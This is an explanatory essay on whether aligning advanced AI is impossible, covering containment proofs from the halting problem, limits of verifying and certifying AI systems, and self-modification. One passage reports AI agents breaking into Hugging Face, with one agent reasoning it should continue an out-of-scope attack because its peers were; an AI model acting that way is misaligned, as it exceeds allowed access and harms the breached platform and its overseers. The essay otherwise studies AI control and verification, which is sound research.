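# Whether aligning advanced AI is impossible, and whether its risks must be accepted as inevitable

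## What impossible alignment and inevitable risk mean

AI alignment means trying to make an artificial intelligence system reliably pursue what its designers, or people generally, want. Some researchers argue that this cannot succeed for advanced AI, however tightly people restrict the system. Others argue that companies and states will build advanced AI anyway, because each fears falling behind the rest, and that everyone will have to live with the danger. Whether these two arguments together leave nothing to do depends on what "impossible" and "inevitable" mean. Writers use both words for different claims, some close to certain and others plainly false.

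### Alignment, control and superintelligence

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry behind alignment to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people had better be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on general-purpose AI, defines alignment as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. This definition concerns what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

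The definition leaves open whose intentions count, and what kind of intentions. Großmann borrows a list from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who distinguishes instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. A system can satisfy one of these and fail another, for example by following an instruction literally in a way that defeats its purpose. Anyone who claims that alignment is impossible therefore needs to specify what the system is supposed to be aligned with. "No system can satisfy everybody's values" is much easier to defend than "no system can keep to a list of approved actions". Großmann calls alignment unsolvable in general, but grants that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions.

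The target of alignment also has to be fixed beforehand. Outcomes alone do not show whether a system is aligned, since an aligned system may do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Conduct that departs from a known intention is a clearer sign of misalignment. Großmann gives the example of AI agents from OpenAI that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. METR, an independent evaluator, called it a misalignment incident. One agent had written that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that it should continue because its peers were doing the same.

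Control is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its aims. People can therefore have control of a misaligned system, for example through a working off switch, or lack control of an aligned one. Definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the loss must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Bengio and colleagues also require that there be no clear path to regaining control. A failed shutdown that engineers fixed the next morning might meet the European definition but would not meet theirs.

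*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that both definitions have the wrong focus, because people care less about steering machines than about being able to set attainable goals and reliably reach them. On this view, humanity could lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Humanity could also keep control of what it cares about without commanding every AI system, so being unable to control an AI does not by itself mean being unable to protect what matters to us. Most of the impossibility arguments, though, concern the narrower ability to direct, correct or stop AI systems.

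Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Artificial general intelligence only has to match people at all or almost all of these tasks. "Advanced AI" loosely covers both. An argument that depends on a machine outwitting its overseers may hold only for superintelligence.

### Limits on the system and limits on its builders

"Restriction" covers two sorts of measure that work at different moments and fail for different reasons.

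Some limits restrict what the system can reach, do or learn. Sandboxing reduces its direct effect on the outside world, for instance by denying it internet access. Filters block particular outputs. Developers can also remove hazardous material from the training data, so that the model never learns a dangerous skill. Containment, in the strict sense, lets a system act only when someone or something has judged the action harmless.

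Other limits apply to the people who build advanced AI. A licensing regime would require permission before training or release, and a treaty would create obligations between states. Existing laws require less. California's SB 53 sets transparency requirements for developers' safety frameworks and for incident reporting, and the EU's AI Act adds duties on safety and copyright. Companies have also set their own limits. OpenAI's voluntary framework, one of those that Bengio and colleagues compare, commits the company to halt further development if a model reaches a "critical" level of dangerous capability, until its safeguards meet a matching standard.

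Claims that AI would be uncontrollable "even if heavily restricted" nearly always refer to restrictions on the system itself rather than on the people who build it. A proof that no sandbox can safely hold a superintelligence doesn't show that licensing would fail, since a regulator can refuse a licence before the system is built. Likewise, evidence that rivals would cheat on a treaty doesn't show whether a sandbox would work.

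### Four claims under one word

"Alignment is impossible" can mean any of the following:

- *Existence*: no aligned advanced system is there to be found, among all the systems anyone could build.
- *Verification*: aligned systems exist, but nobody can establish that a given system is one of them.
- *Practice*: people could build one, but not in the time they have or at a cost they would bear.
- *Durability*: people could build one, but it would not stay aligned.

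The existence claim, that no aligned AI system can exist, is the strongest, and without qualification it is false. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) treats an AI system as a program M that takes an input i and returns an output M(i). A second program, the judge J, takes an input and an output and returns 1 if the output is acceptable and 0 if it is not. M is aligned when J(i, M(i)) = 1 for every input i. Suppose that a blank reply is always acceptable. Then a simple program that returns a blank reply to every input is aligned.

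There are two replies to the idle-program objection. Inaction is sometimes harmful, as with an autopilot, and then the idle program fails the judge. One can also say that alignment means actively pursuing what people want, which an idle program does not do. This second reply adds a requirement of usefulness, which is better stated openly. A serious existence claim is that no system M both satisfies the judge on every input and does useful work above some level u, and whoever makes the claim has to specify u.

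*On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025) presents a choice in which developers can keep a mathematical safety guarantee by holding a system below a certain complexity, but must then give up useful real-world performance. This sets a high standard for "useful", since simple software already does much of the world's work. Anthropic does not regard an idle system as a solution. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how its models should behave, the company writes that "unhelpfulness is never trivially 'safe'" and counts excessive caution as a risk as real as harmfulness.

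Melo and colleagues also describe an aligned system that can still do useful work. It runs M and shows the output to the judge, J. If J approves, the system releases the output; otherwise, it releases a stock reply already known to be acceptable. The combined system is aligned by construction, and it loses usefulness only on inputs where M would have misbehaved. This works only if M always finishes its computation and somebody can write J. As Melo and colleagues acknowledge, writing J is the hard part in practice. The filter therefore does not solve alignment, but it shifts the dispute from whether a useful aligned system can exist to whether anyone can write down what counts as acceptable.

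*The Alignment Trap* (2025) offers a proof that safe policies occupy a "measure-zero" part of the space of all possible policies, which means, roughly, that a policy drawn at random has zero probability of being safe. This cannot show that no safe policy exists. The whole numbers also have measure zero on the number line, and anyone can name one. Developers do not pick systems at random; they train them towards a goal and can build safety properties into the design. The result might support the claim that alignment is difficult if training resembled a random draw closely enough.

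The verification claim has much better support. Melo and colleagues show that no program can take an arbitrary AI system and always decide correctly whether it is aligned. Earlier computability proofs reached similar results, including one from 2021 on containing superintelligence. But Melo and colleagues also describe an infinite family of provably aligned systems, which designers could assemble from components and operations already proved safe. Similarly, no general method can decide whether any given program will ever stop running, yet people routinely write programs and prove that they stop. The remaining uncertainty is about systems that nobody designed to be provably aligned, some of which may still be aligned.

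No theorem could settle the claim that alignment is impossible in practice, because it depends on how fast research goes, how much money people will spend and how long they will wait. Delay could therefore prove the claim false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a prominent critic of AI development, wants all of it to stop until researchers have solved alignment. That demand makes sense as a temporary measure only if alignment is out of reach for now but not forever.

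Alignment may not be durable, because both the system and its target can change. The system may change through self-modification, or because competition favours copies that persist at the expense of their purpose. The target may change because social norms shift over the decades, and Großmann points out that widespread use of AI may itself shift them. A claim about durability needs a time horizon and a tolerance for error, since no machine lasts forever and few are perfect. The tolerance matters at scale, because a system that goes wrong once in a million uses will go wrong a thousand times a day if people use it a billion times a day.

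### Three claims about what is inevitable

The weakest inevitability claim is that somebody will eventually build advanced AI. This is hard to deny if advanced AI is physically possible and civilisation continues. But the claim would hold whether advanced AI were delayed by ten years or two hundred, so very little follows from it about what anyone should do now.

A stronger claim is that no single actor can prevent it. If one company stops, its competitors can continue, and if one country bans the work, the work may move abroad. People usually mean this when they say that if we do not build it, someone else will, and it is often a plausible description of one developer's position among several.

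Only the strongest version also rules out prevention by joint action, whether through a law, an agreement among the few companies and states able to do the work, or a treaty with inspections. It does not follow from the claim about single actors. A quota that binds a whole fishing fleet can sometimes save a fishery, even though one boat staying in port cannot. To establish collective inevitability, one would have to show that agreements would fail, for example because parties have incentives to cheat or because hidden development is difficult to detect. Bengio and colleagues take the opposite view and call the trajectory of general-purpose AI "not fixed", with plausible outcomes for 2030 ranging from a plateau near present capabilities to dramatic acceleration. This judgement by a large group of experts hardly refutes the strong claim, but it leaves the burden of proof with whoever asserts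 it.

### The argument for acceptance, and the premise it leaves out

In its usual form the pessimistic argument has three steps:

1. Nobody can align advanced AI.
2. Somebody will build it anyway.
3. Therefore people must accept the risk.

Even on their strongest reading, steps 1 and 2 establish only that unaligned advanced AI will one day exist, which is not enough to establish step 3. Nobody can prevent earthquakes, but builders in Tokyo still reinforce their towers. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and people can often reduce one or the other even when they can't prevent the hazard. With AI, they might delay the most dangerous systems, limit their number, deny them access to weapons or power grids, or make institutions better able to withstand a crisis. Step 3 therefore needs a further premise, that nothing anyone can do would meaningfully reduce the risk. This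 premise usually goes unstated, and it is far stronger than the other two because it has to be true of every available measure, both alone and in combination.

The argument also weakens if its terms change meaning between steps. If step 1 rests on the verification claim, the system that somebody builds might still be aligned. If step 1 rests on the practical claim, that claim might become false with more time. If step 2 means only that no single actor can prevent development, a joint prohibition remains possible, and step 1 becomes a reason to seek one.

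People who accept something like step 1 draw quite different conclusions. Großmann holds that general guarantees of alignment are out of reach and concludes that society should spend now on mitigating harm and making institutions more resilient, because a solution may never come.

### Tolerating a risk and resigning oneself to it

Defenders of acceptance can point out that engineers routinely accept risk, since no bridge or reactor is perfectly safe even after reasonable precautions, but engineers attach conditions to it. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out these conditions in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear plant. It defines tolerating a risk as living with it to gain certain benefits, confident that someone is controlling it properly, while keeping it under review and reducing it further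 where possible. An acceptable risk, by contrast, is one people take "pretty well as it is".

The Health and Safety Executive sorts risks into three groups. Some risks are so great, or their outcomes so bad, that society must refuse them altogether. Others are so small that no further precaution is necessary. Risks in between must be reduced to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", given the benefits of the activity and the cost of further reduction. The regulator adds that the final judgement belongs to the people who bear the risk, not to experts alone.

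In European AI law, "acceptable" means something closer to the British "tolerable". Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9* of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The residual risk must then be "judged to be acceptable", and providers must keep reviewing it throughout the system's life. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* links this requirement to the engineers' principle of reasonable practicability. Article 9 covers only risks that better design, development or technical information could reasonably reduce, so it offers no procedure for accepting a danger that nobody can reduce.

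Resigned acceptance is the view that people cannot meaningfully reduce the risk and should live with it. People who hold this view are willing to bear a risk, as the engineers are, but they leave out the review, the further reduction and the option of refusal. Someone who believes step 1 also cannot easily use the engineers' terms. A risk is tolerable in the regulator's sense only if there is confidence that it is under proper control, and there is no basis for that confidence with an AI system that nobody can align or control. If the possible outcome is also catastrophic, the regulator's tests point towards refusing the risk altogether.

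## The 2021 proof that no program can contain every superintelligence

A mathematical version of the claim that nobody can verify an advanced AI system drew wide press attention in early 2021. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argued that no program could reliably decide when to let a superintelligence act. The proof is only a few lines long, but it depends on older results about what computers cannot do.

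### Turing machines and the halting problem

A Turing machine is a simplified mathematical model of a computer, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It works on an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol. A head sits over one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of a finite number of states. A table of rules determines each step. For example, if the machine is in state 1 and the head is over a blank, a rule might make it write a 1, move one square to the right and switch to state 2. The machine follows its table until it enters a halting state, and its output is whatever is on the tape when it halts. If it never enters a halting state, it runs forever.

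Computer scientists generally accept that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step calculation, an assumption known as the Church–Turing thesis. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the limits of Turing machines also apply to every physical device. A superintelligence might calculate much faster than existing computers, but it could not compute anything that no Turing machine can compute. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a description of any other machine and its input and produce the result that machine would have produced. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory were unlimited.

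It is often obvious whether a program will stop. A program that counts to ten stops, and one that keeps adding 1 to a number does not. Other cases are very hard. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine with only 25 states that checks the even numbers above 2 and halts if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes, so it halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous problem from 1742, is false.

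The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly determines, for any program and any input, whether the program would stop. No such program exists. If one did, called H, someone could use it to build another program, Q, which takes the code of a program P and uses H to check whether P would halt when given its own code as input. If H outputs yes, Q loops forever. If H outputs no, Q stops at once. When Q runs on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what H predicts, so H is wrong about Q.

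Alfonseca and colleagues credit this result to Turing, as most textbooks do. Hamkins and Nenu point out in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) that the word "halt" does not appear in Turing's 1936 paper, which proved closely related problems undecidable. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the problem its name in 1958.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem covers any property that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. No single program can decide whether any given program has such a property. For example, no checker can tell for every program whether it will ever output the letter X. The theorem doesn't cover questions about how a program is built, and some of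 those are easy to answer, such as how many states a Turing machine has. Alfonseca and colleagues state the theorem for "any non-trivial property" of a Turing machine, which is too broad.

### The proof, line by line

Alfonseca and colleagues begin with a generous assumption, that people could write a perfectly reliable set of control strategies in a precise programming language. The difficulty of defining harm therefore plays no part in the proof. They write R for the AI system's program and D for its input, which is the state of the world. The argument then runs as follows:

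1. Harm(R, D) is a function that returns TRUE if running R on D would harm humans and FALSE if it would not. Finding such a function is the *harming problem*.
2. Control(R, D) calls Harm(R, D). It blocks R if the answer is TRUE and lets R run if the answer is FALSE. The *containment problem* consists of the two functions together.
3. HaltHarm(T, I) is a program with two instructions. It runs an arbitrary Turing machine T on an input I, and then it runs HarmHumans(), a program that harms people and takes a finite time.
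4. Running T on I harms nobody, because a Turing machine is isolated from the outside world. HaltHarm reaches its second instruction only if T halts. It therefore harms humans if T halts on I, and otherwise it does not.
5. Suppose that Harm always answers correctly, and ask it about HaltHarm with the input (T, I). It returns TRUE exactly when T halts on I.
6. Harm would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible. No such function exists, so the harming problem is undecidable. This is Theorem 1.

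Control cannot be computed either, because a Control that always decided correctly would reveal whether R was harmful. If T is the Goldbach machine, for example, HaltHarm is dangerous only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so a perfect checker would have to settle the conjecture before letting the program run.

Theorem 1 concerns all programs, but a superintelligence is one program, so Alfonseca and colleagues add Assumption 2 to apply the theorem to it. The assumption is that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, that D includes every input such a machine can take, and that the language of R contains at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable (Corollary 3).

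Part of this step is sound. Hamkins and Nenu note that the halting problem is undecidable even for one fixed machine, if that machine is universal. No program can tell, for every input, whether such a machine will stop. Considering only a single AI system therefore does not by itself avoid undecidability. If the system would run any program it came across and do harm whenever that program finished, no checker could predict its behaviour in every state of the world.

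But Assumption 2 covers only what the system is *able* to do. A system might be able to run any program in a sealed workspace but never carry out a harmful operation, whatever the result. It would satisfy the assumption as worded and be harmless on every input. The corollary needs the stronger premise that the system's harmful actions depend on the outcomes of arbitrary computations.

### The conclusions that Alfonseca and colleagues draw

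The 2021 paper interprets its corollary more modestly than its title suggests. It says that no single algorithm can solve every instance of the containment problem, but that the same is true of checking source code, where programmers have made progress with approximate methods. In the best case, people would face an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This passage is not in the 2016 preprint, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues). The preprint's abstract also called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract says this only of "total containment".

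Any checker that always gives an answer must be wrong about infinitely many programs, because anyone could fix a finite number of mistakes by attaching a list of corrections. These mistakes need not lead to disaster, since they can all be false alarms. A checker that blocks everything it cannot prove harmless will stop many harmless programs but never release a harmful one. Alfonseca and colleagues count this as a failure, because by their definition a containable system must be free to act whenever there is no reason to predict harm. Their theorem therefore rules out a checker that blocks every harmful program and allows every harmless one. How often a checker errs also depends on which programs it is given. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) ran simulations on random programs and found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical".

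Co-author Iyad Rahwan raised a more practical worry in the Max Planck Society's press release about the work, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. An operator would not know whether the containment algorithm was still analysing the threat or had stopped to contain the AI, and Rahwan concluded that this would make the algorithm unusable. The operator could deal with this by setting a deadline, such as treating an hour without an answer as a refusal, though this would cause more false alarms.

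The paper closes with a comparison to everyday software. People run billions of programs without any formal guarantee. Nobody can prove that opening a phone application will not set off a chain of events that launches missiles, but people use their phones anyway, and nothing of the kind has happened. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that such practical confidence would extend to superintelligence, but they concede that computability theory cannot answer the question. They do not adopt the wider thesis of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, whom they cite for the view that an AI should never leave its box. They maintain that mathematics limits the use of one AI to guarantee zero catastrophic risk from another. This follows if the guarantee has to work for every possible AI, but not if it only has to cover an AI designed with a proof of safety in mind.

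They also conclude from Rice's theorem that people might not even know when superintelligence had arrived, because whether a machine is intelligent is undecidable too. Fox disputes this. Intelligence seems to depend partly on speed, since few people would call a chatbot clever if it took a year to answer each question, however good its answers. Rice's theorem does not apply to speed, which is a matter of how a program computes rather than what it computes. Fox makes the same objection about containment, which can also depend on how a program computes. A machine could write a secret into its memory, where an observer might read it, then erase it and produce an innocent output. The objection does not affect Theorem 1, because its proof uses the halting problem directly, not Rice's theorem.

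### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

Researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge replied within weeks, worried that press coverage would make work on AI safety look pointless. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but rejects the usual reading of it. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for arbitrary programs, whereas engineers want to know about the particular program they are working on. For example, it is easy to predict the behaviour of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

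Engineers can also design code to be checked. In formal verification, they prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, as they have done for an operating system. CSER applies the same idea to Assumption 2, arguing that designers could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. Similarly, a person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people act for reasons and do not pick programs at random.

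Alfonseca and colleagues illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle that has since become a good test of this reply. Among the Turing machines with a given number of states, the busy beaver is the one that writes the most symbols before halting. No general method can identify it. In 2021 the five-state case was still open, and nobody had managed to prove that about 40 of the machines run forever. Blanchard and colleagues have now settled the case with a computer-checked proof that determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts. They did this without a universal method, using several general-purpose techniques for almost all of the machines and individual proofs for the last 13.

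The same work shows how quickly particular programs become difficult. CSER maintains that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. But nobody designed the 13 difficult machines to be that way, and one of them runs for more than 10^51 steps before it settles into a repeating pattern. Blanchard and colleagues already know of six-state machines whose outcome is unresolved and looks mathematically hard to determine. An AI system is vastly larger than any of these, and a proof about a particular program can be possible but still hard to find.

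Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated the reply about particular programs. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those used in train scheduling. A superintelligence would be written in a Turing-complete language, which can express any computation, and it would have powerful sensors and take the state of the world as its input. They consider these features unavoidable if people want help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, so a program simple enough to verify would be too weak for those problems.

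As a claim about computability, this is unconvincing. Programmers write nearly all software in Turing-complete languages, including software they later prove correct. Hard problems do not require unlimited computation either. A system that designs a vaccine has to finish while the epidemic is still going on, so it can run under a time limit. Even a limit of ten years on the world's largest computer would not exclude any answer that people are waiting for. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) notes that when programs have a maximum number of steps and a maximum number of possible states, a checker can decide their properties by going through every case.

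The argument is much stronger as a claim about practice. Checking every case soon becomes infeasible. A proof about an operating system also concerns events inside a computer, while harm to people depends on how the rest of the world responds, and nobody has a specification for that. Engineers also don't choose a large neural network in quite the way that CSER's reply suggests. They choose a training procedure, which adjusts billions of numbers until the network performs well. The result is a particular program, but nobody designed it to be checkable. CSER itself warns that complex programs may have unintended consequences and calls this a great potential source of risk. The practical obstacle is therefore serious, but better methods could reduce it, which is not true of the obstacle in Theorem 1.

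### Systems that always halt

Melo and colleagues accept that no verifier can check every AI system, and prove it with a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verifier predicts. They conclude that developers should build systems whose design guarantees the property they want, instead of training arbitrary systems and checking them afterwards. The journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025), develops their idea of assembling such systems from components and operations already proved safe.

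For example, a network might score how likely it is that a picture shows a cat. The score must lie between 0 and 1 to be read as a probability, and designers can guarantee this by adding a final function that maps every number into that range. The average of two such scores will also lie between 0 and 1, but their sum may not, so addition is not on the list of permitted operations. No comparable list exists for a property like "harms nobody", and two instructions that are harmless separately may do damage in sequence.

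Halting is easier to preserve. The most common neural networks pass their input through a fixed number of layers, and each layer performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication, so the network always halts. A checker can therefore run the network on every possible input and pass each output to the judge program J. If J also always halts, the network's alignment is decidable.

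The drawback is the number of inputs to check. An input of L bits can take 2^L different values, since each extra bit doubles the count. The times below are for a checker that tests a billion billion (10^18) inputs every second, with text stored at eight bits per character.

| Input length L | Equivalent in text | Inputs to check (2^L) | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 2.5 characters | 1,048,576 | about a trillionth of a second |
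| 80 bits | 10 characters | 1.2 × 10^24 | two weeks |
| 1,000 bits | 125 characters | 1.1 × 10^301 | 3 × 10^275 years |

The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old, so exhaustive checking is already infeasible for inputs one sentence long. Melo and colleagues call the problem decidable but intractable. They prefer their filter, in which J screens each output as the network produces it. The filter avoids checking exponentially many inputs, but like the exhaustive check, it works only if the network always halts.

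Running the network in a loop removes that guarantee. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes a limited amount of computation. The text ends when the model produces an end-of-text marker, but nothing ensures that it will, so developers cap the number of tokens. An AI agent adds a second loop around the first, in which a program feeds the model's output and the results of its actions back in as input until the task is complete. If the task is never completed, there is no finished output for the judge to examine. A judge designed for single outputs may also approve each of a thousand steps but miss their combined effect.

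A Turing machine has the same structure. Each step is trivial and always finishes, and the halting problem arises only because the steps repeat without limit. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* that a single transformer, the type of network behind current language models, cannot do everything that Turing machines can if its numerical precision is finite. It cannot even do arithmetic if the sums may be arbitrarily long. But an agent that uses such transformers in a loop, with a memory and simple tools, can reproduce any Turing machine. The ability that Assumption 2 requires is thus less exotic than it sounds. Melo and colleagues add that the most autonomous agents write and execute their own code, which is close to the design that CSER recommended avoiding.

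The halting problem is decidable for real computers because their memory is finite. A finite machine must eventually halt or return to an earlier state, after which it will loop forever. Melo and colleagues agree, but point out that this helps little in practice. A machine with a megabit of memory, about enough for a small photograph, has 2^1,000,000 possible states, a number with more than 300,000 digits. They want designers to impose a limit that can be checked, on the order of 2^80. They would also like the system to end in one of about 32 final states, few enough for human specialists to study each one.

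The simplest way to impose a limit is a counter that stops the whole agent after a fixed number of steps. Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, through the utility function U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t). Here R(s) is the reward for reaching state s, and C(t) is a penalty that grows with running time t until it exceeds any possible reward. If the highest reward is 100 and the penalty is e^(0.1t), for example, this happens at step 47. Unlike a counter outside the system's reach, this method works only if the system pursues the goal it was given, which is in doubt.

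Melo and colleagues are explicit that halting does not make a system aligned, but only makes it possible for a program to determine whether it is. An agent that must stop after a million steps can still do serious harm at the tenth step. The counter also has to cover every program the agent starts, because a copy launched on another computer would otherwise keep running after the original stopped.

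## Results of 2026 on certifying that an AI system is safe

A system that always halts can still be unsafe, so someone has to check it. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, sets out three properties that an ideal checking procedure would have:

- *Soundness*: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- *Completeness*: it never rejects an aligned one.
- *Tractability*: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, such as the square or the cube.

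Each property is easy to get alone. For example, a procedure that rejects every system is sound, and one that certifies every system is complete. Agarwal's trilemma is that no procedure can have all three properties if alignment means correct behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. The result holds even if alignment need not be perfect. Each system has an alignment score between 0 and 1, and it counts as aligned if the score reaches 1 − δ, where δ is an agreed tolerance.

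The trilemma combines two barriers. The semantic barrier is how hard it is to work out what a system will do, and the statistical barrier is how little a finite number of tests can show.

### The cost of checking a neural network

The semantic barrier is that no sound and complete procedure is tractable. For systems that can run any program, this follows from Rice's theorem, and more computing time would not help. Agarwal concedes that deployed language models are not in this class because they have fixed context windows and limited numerical precision. For them, the argument for the barrier relies on a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues about networks of ReLU units.

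A ReLU unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero, so it is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network's output is a linear function of its input, which is easy to check. But k units have up to 2^k combinations of on and off, and an exact checker may have to go through a large share of them. Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. A fast method that worked for every network would therefore solve thousands of other problems, including some in scheduling and route planning, for which nobody has found a fast method. Most computer scientists think none exists, and Agarwal's proof assumes this.

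Großmann cites a 2026 proof that checking can be even harder for one simplified kind of transformer, but describes all these results as worst-case. They make a general procedure for checking networks unlikely, though they don't show that every network is hard to check.

### Two classifiers that most tests cannot tell apart

Agarwal illustrates the statistical barrier with a system that has a single parameter, a threshold θ between 0 and 1. The system takes a number x in the same range and outputs 1 if x is greater than θ, and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if it outputs 1 on at least 95% of inputs, so θ must be 0.05 or less. A system with θ = 0.04 is therefore aligned, with a score of 0.96, and one with θ = 0.06 is misaligned, with a score of 0.94. Their outputs differ only for inputs above 0.04 and up to 0.06. If no test falls in that interval, the tester sees identical results and has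 to reach the same verdict on both systems, which means either certifying the misaligned one (unsound) or rejecting the aligned one (incomplete).

The same reasoning shows how wide a range of aligned thresholds a sound procedure may have to reject. Running n tests divides the range from 0 to 1 into n + 1 gaps, at least one of which has a width of 1/(n + 1) or more. Suppose the boundary between aligned and misaligned thresholds is in the middle of that gap. Every threshold in the gap produces the same test results, so a sound procedure has to reject them all, including the aligned ones in the lower half, which is at least 1/(2(n + 1)) wide. With nine tests, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, this minimum width is 0.05. If the boundary is also at 0.05, the tester has to reject every aligned system.

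Anyone who knows that the boundary is 0.05 can do far better than those nine tests with a single test at exactly x = 0.05. If the output is 1, the threshold is below 0.05 and the system is aligned. If the output is 0, the threshold is 0.05 or more, and the system is misaligned unless its threshold is exactly 0.05. The test never certifies a misaligned system, and it wrongly rejects only one aligned system out of infinitely many. Completeness still fails, since no finite number of tests can separate a threshold of exactly 0.05 from every threshold slightly above it, but the loss is a single point, far smaller than the bound.

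This does not contradict the bound, because its proof fixes the tests first and then places the boundary where nothing was tested. A tester normally knows the standard before testing. Still, the order of the proof is relevant to large networks, because people may know exactly what they want from a system and have no idea which inputs will make it fail.

People can also learn about a system by inspecting it. Someone who opens the file and reads θ = 0.04 needs no tests. Agarwal's definition gives the checking procedure the whole system as its input, but the proof of the statistical barrier lets the procedure learn only from outputs. The barrier therefore limits black-box testing, in which nobody looks inside the system. Agarwal also maintains that the barrier would remain even if someone found a fast method for all NP-complete problems. That is not true for a ReLU network whose parameters people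 can read, because they could use such a method to determine whether the network has the properties that Katz and colleagues studied, without testing it.

### What any two of the properties can provide

Agarwal shows that each pair of properties is achievable, and existing methods already provide them.

| Properties kept | Property given up | Existing methods | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness and completeness | Tractability | Exact solvers, such as Reluplex and Marabou | Running time can grow exponentially with the network |
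| Soundness and tractability | Completeness | Bound propagation | Covers a limited range of inputs and may give no answer |
| Completeness and tractability | Soundness | Benchmarks, red-teaming and other scores | Misaligned systems can pass |

Bound propagation takes a whole range of inputs, calculates the lowest and highest value each unit could reach, layer by layer, and so gives guaranteed limits on the output. Agarwal trained a small network whose output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1, and applied the method to larger and larger parts of that region. The method certified parts covering up to 49% of the region, but was inconclusive for those covering 64% or more. For the whole region, the guaranteed minimum output was only 0.0002.

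Agarwal treats this as confirmation of the statistical barrier, but the method covered infinitely many inputs in one pass, without running any tests. It failed either because its limits were too loose or because the network, which was only 95% accurate, broke the rule somewhere. An exact solver could determine which. Each of the network's 32 hidden units switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Since 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces, there are at most 529 linear functions to check. All three properties are therefore achievable in practice for a network this small, but not for large language models, because the number of pieces grows very rapidly with depth and the number of inputs.

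Developers now mostly rely on scores and tests, which give up soundness. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. Agarwal accepts the figure but notes that it comes from an internal set of test prompts and does not bound the model's behaviour on other prompts. Random testing can add a weaker, statistical guarantee. About 3,000 tests without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, provided that later inputs resemble the tests, but people trying to break the system will look for inputs that don't. Agarwal wants anyone making a safety claim to state which property it gives up, what it covers and what it leaves out, and adds that this is "not a counsel of despair".

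### When a certified system rewrites itself

A safety certificate may no longer be valid if the system changes after the check. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that no algorithm can certify in advance that a self-modifying system will stay safe.

He describes self-modification as a rule Φ that turns a program x into a new program Φ(x). The rule depends only on what x computes, and it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. He then considers the programs whose status as safe or unsafe Φ doesn't change. This group includes some programs but not all, and membership depends only on what a program computes, so by Rice's theorem no algorithm can decide membership for every program.

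From this he concludes that even if people know the present version of a system is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. He therefore argues that only a system that has stopped changing what it computes, which he calls narrow AI, can have lasting certification.

His own example shows a gap between the theorem and the conclusion. In the example, "safe" means that a program gives an answer for every input, and Φ replaces each program with one that gives no answer for any input except 0, so no rewritten program is safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe can therefore predict that the next version will be unsafe. The theorem holds in this case only because nobody can always tell whether the *present* version is safe.

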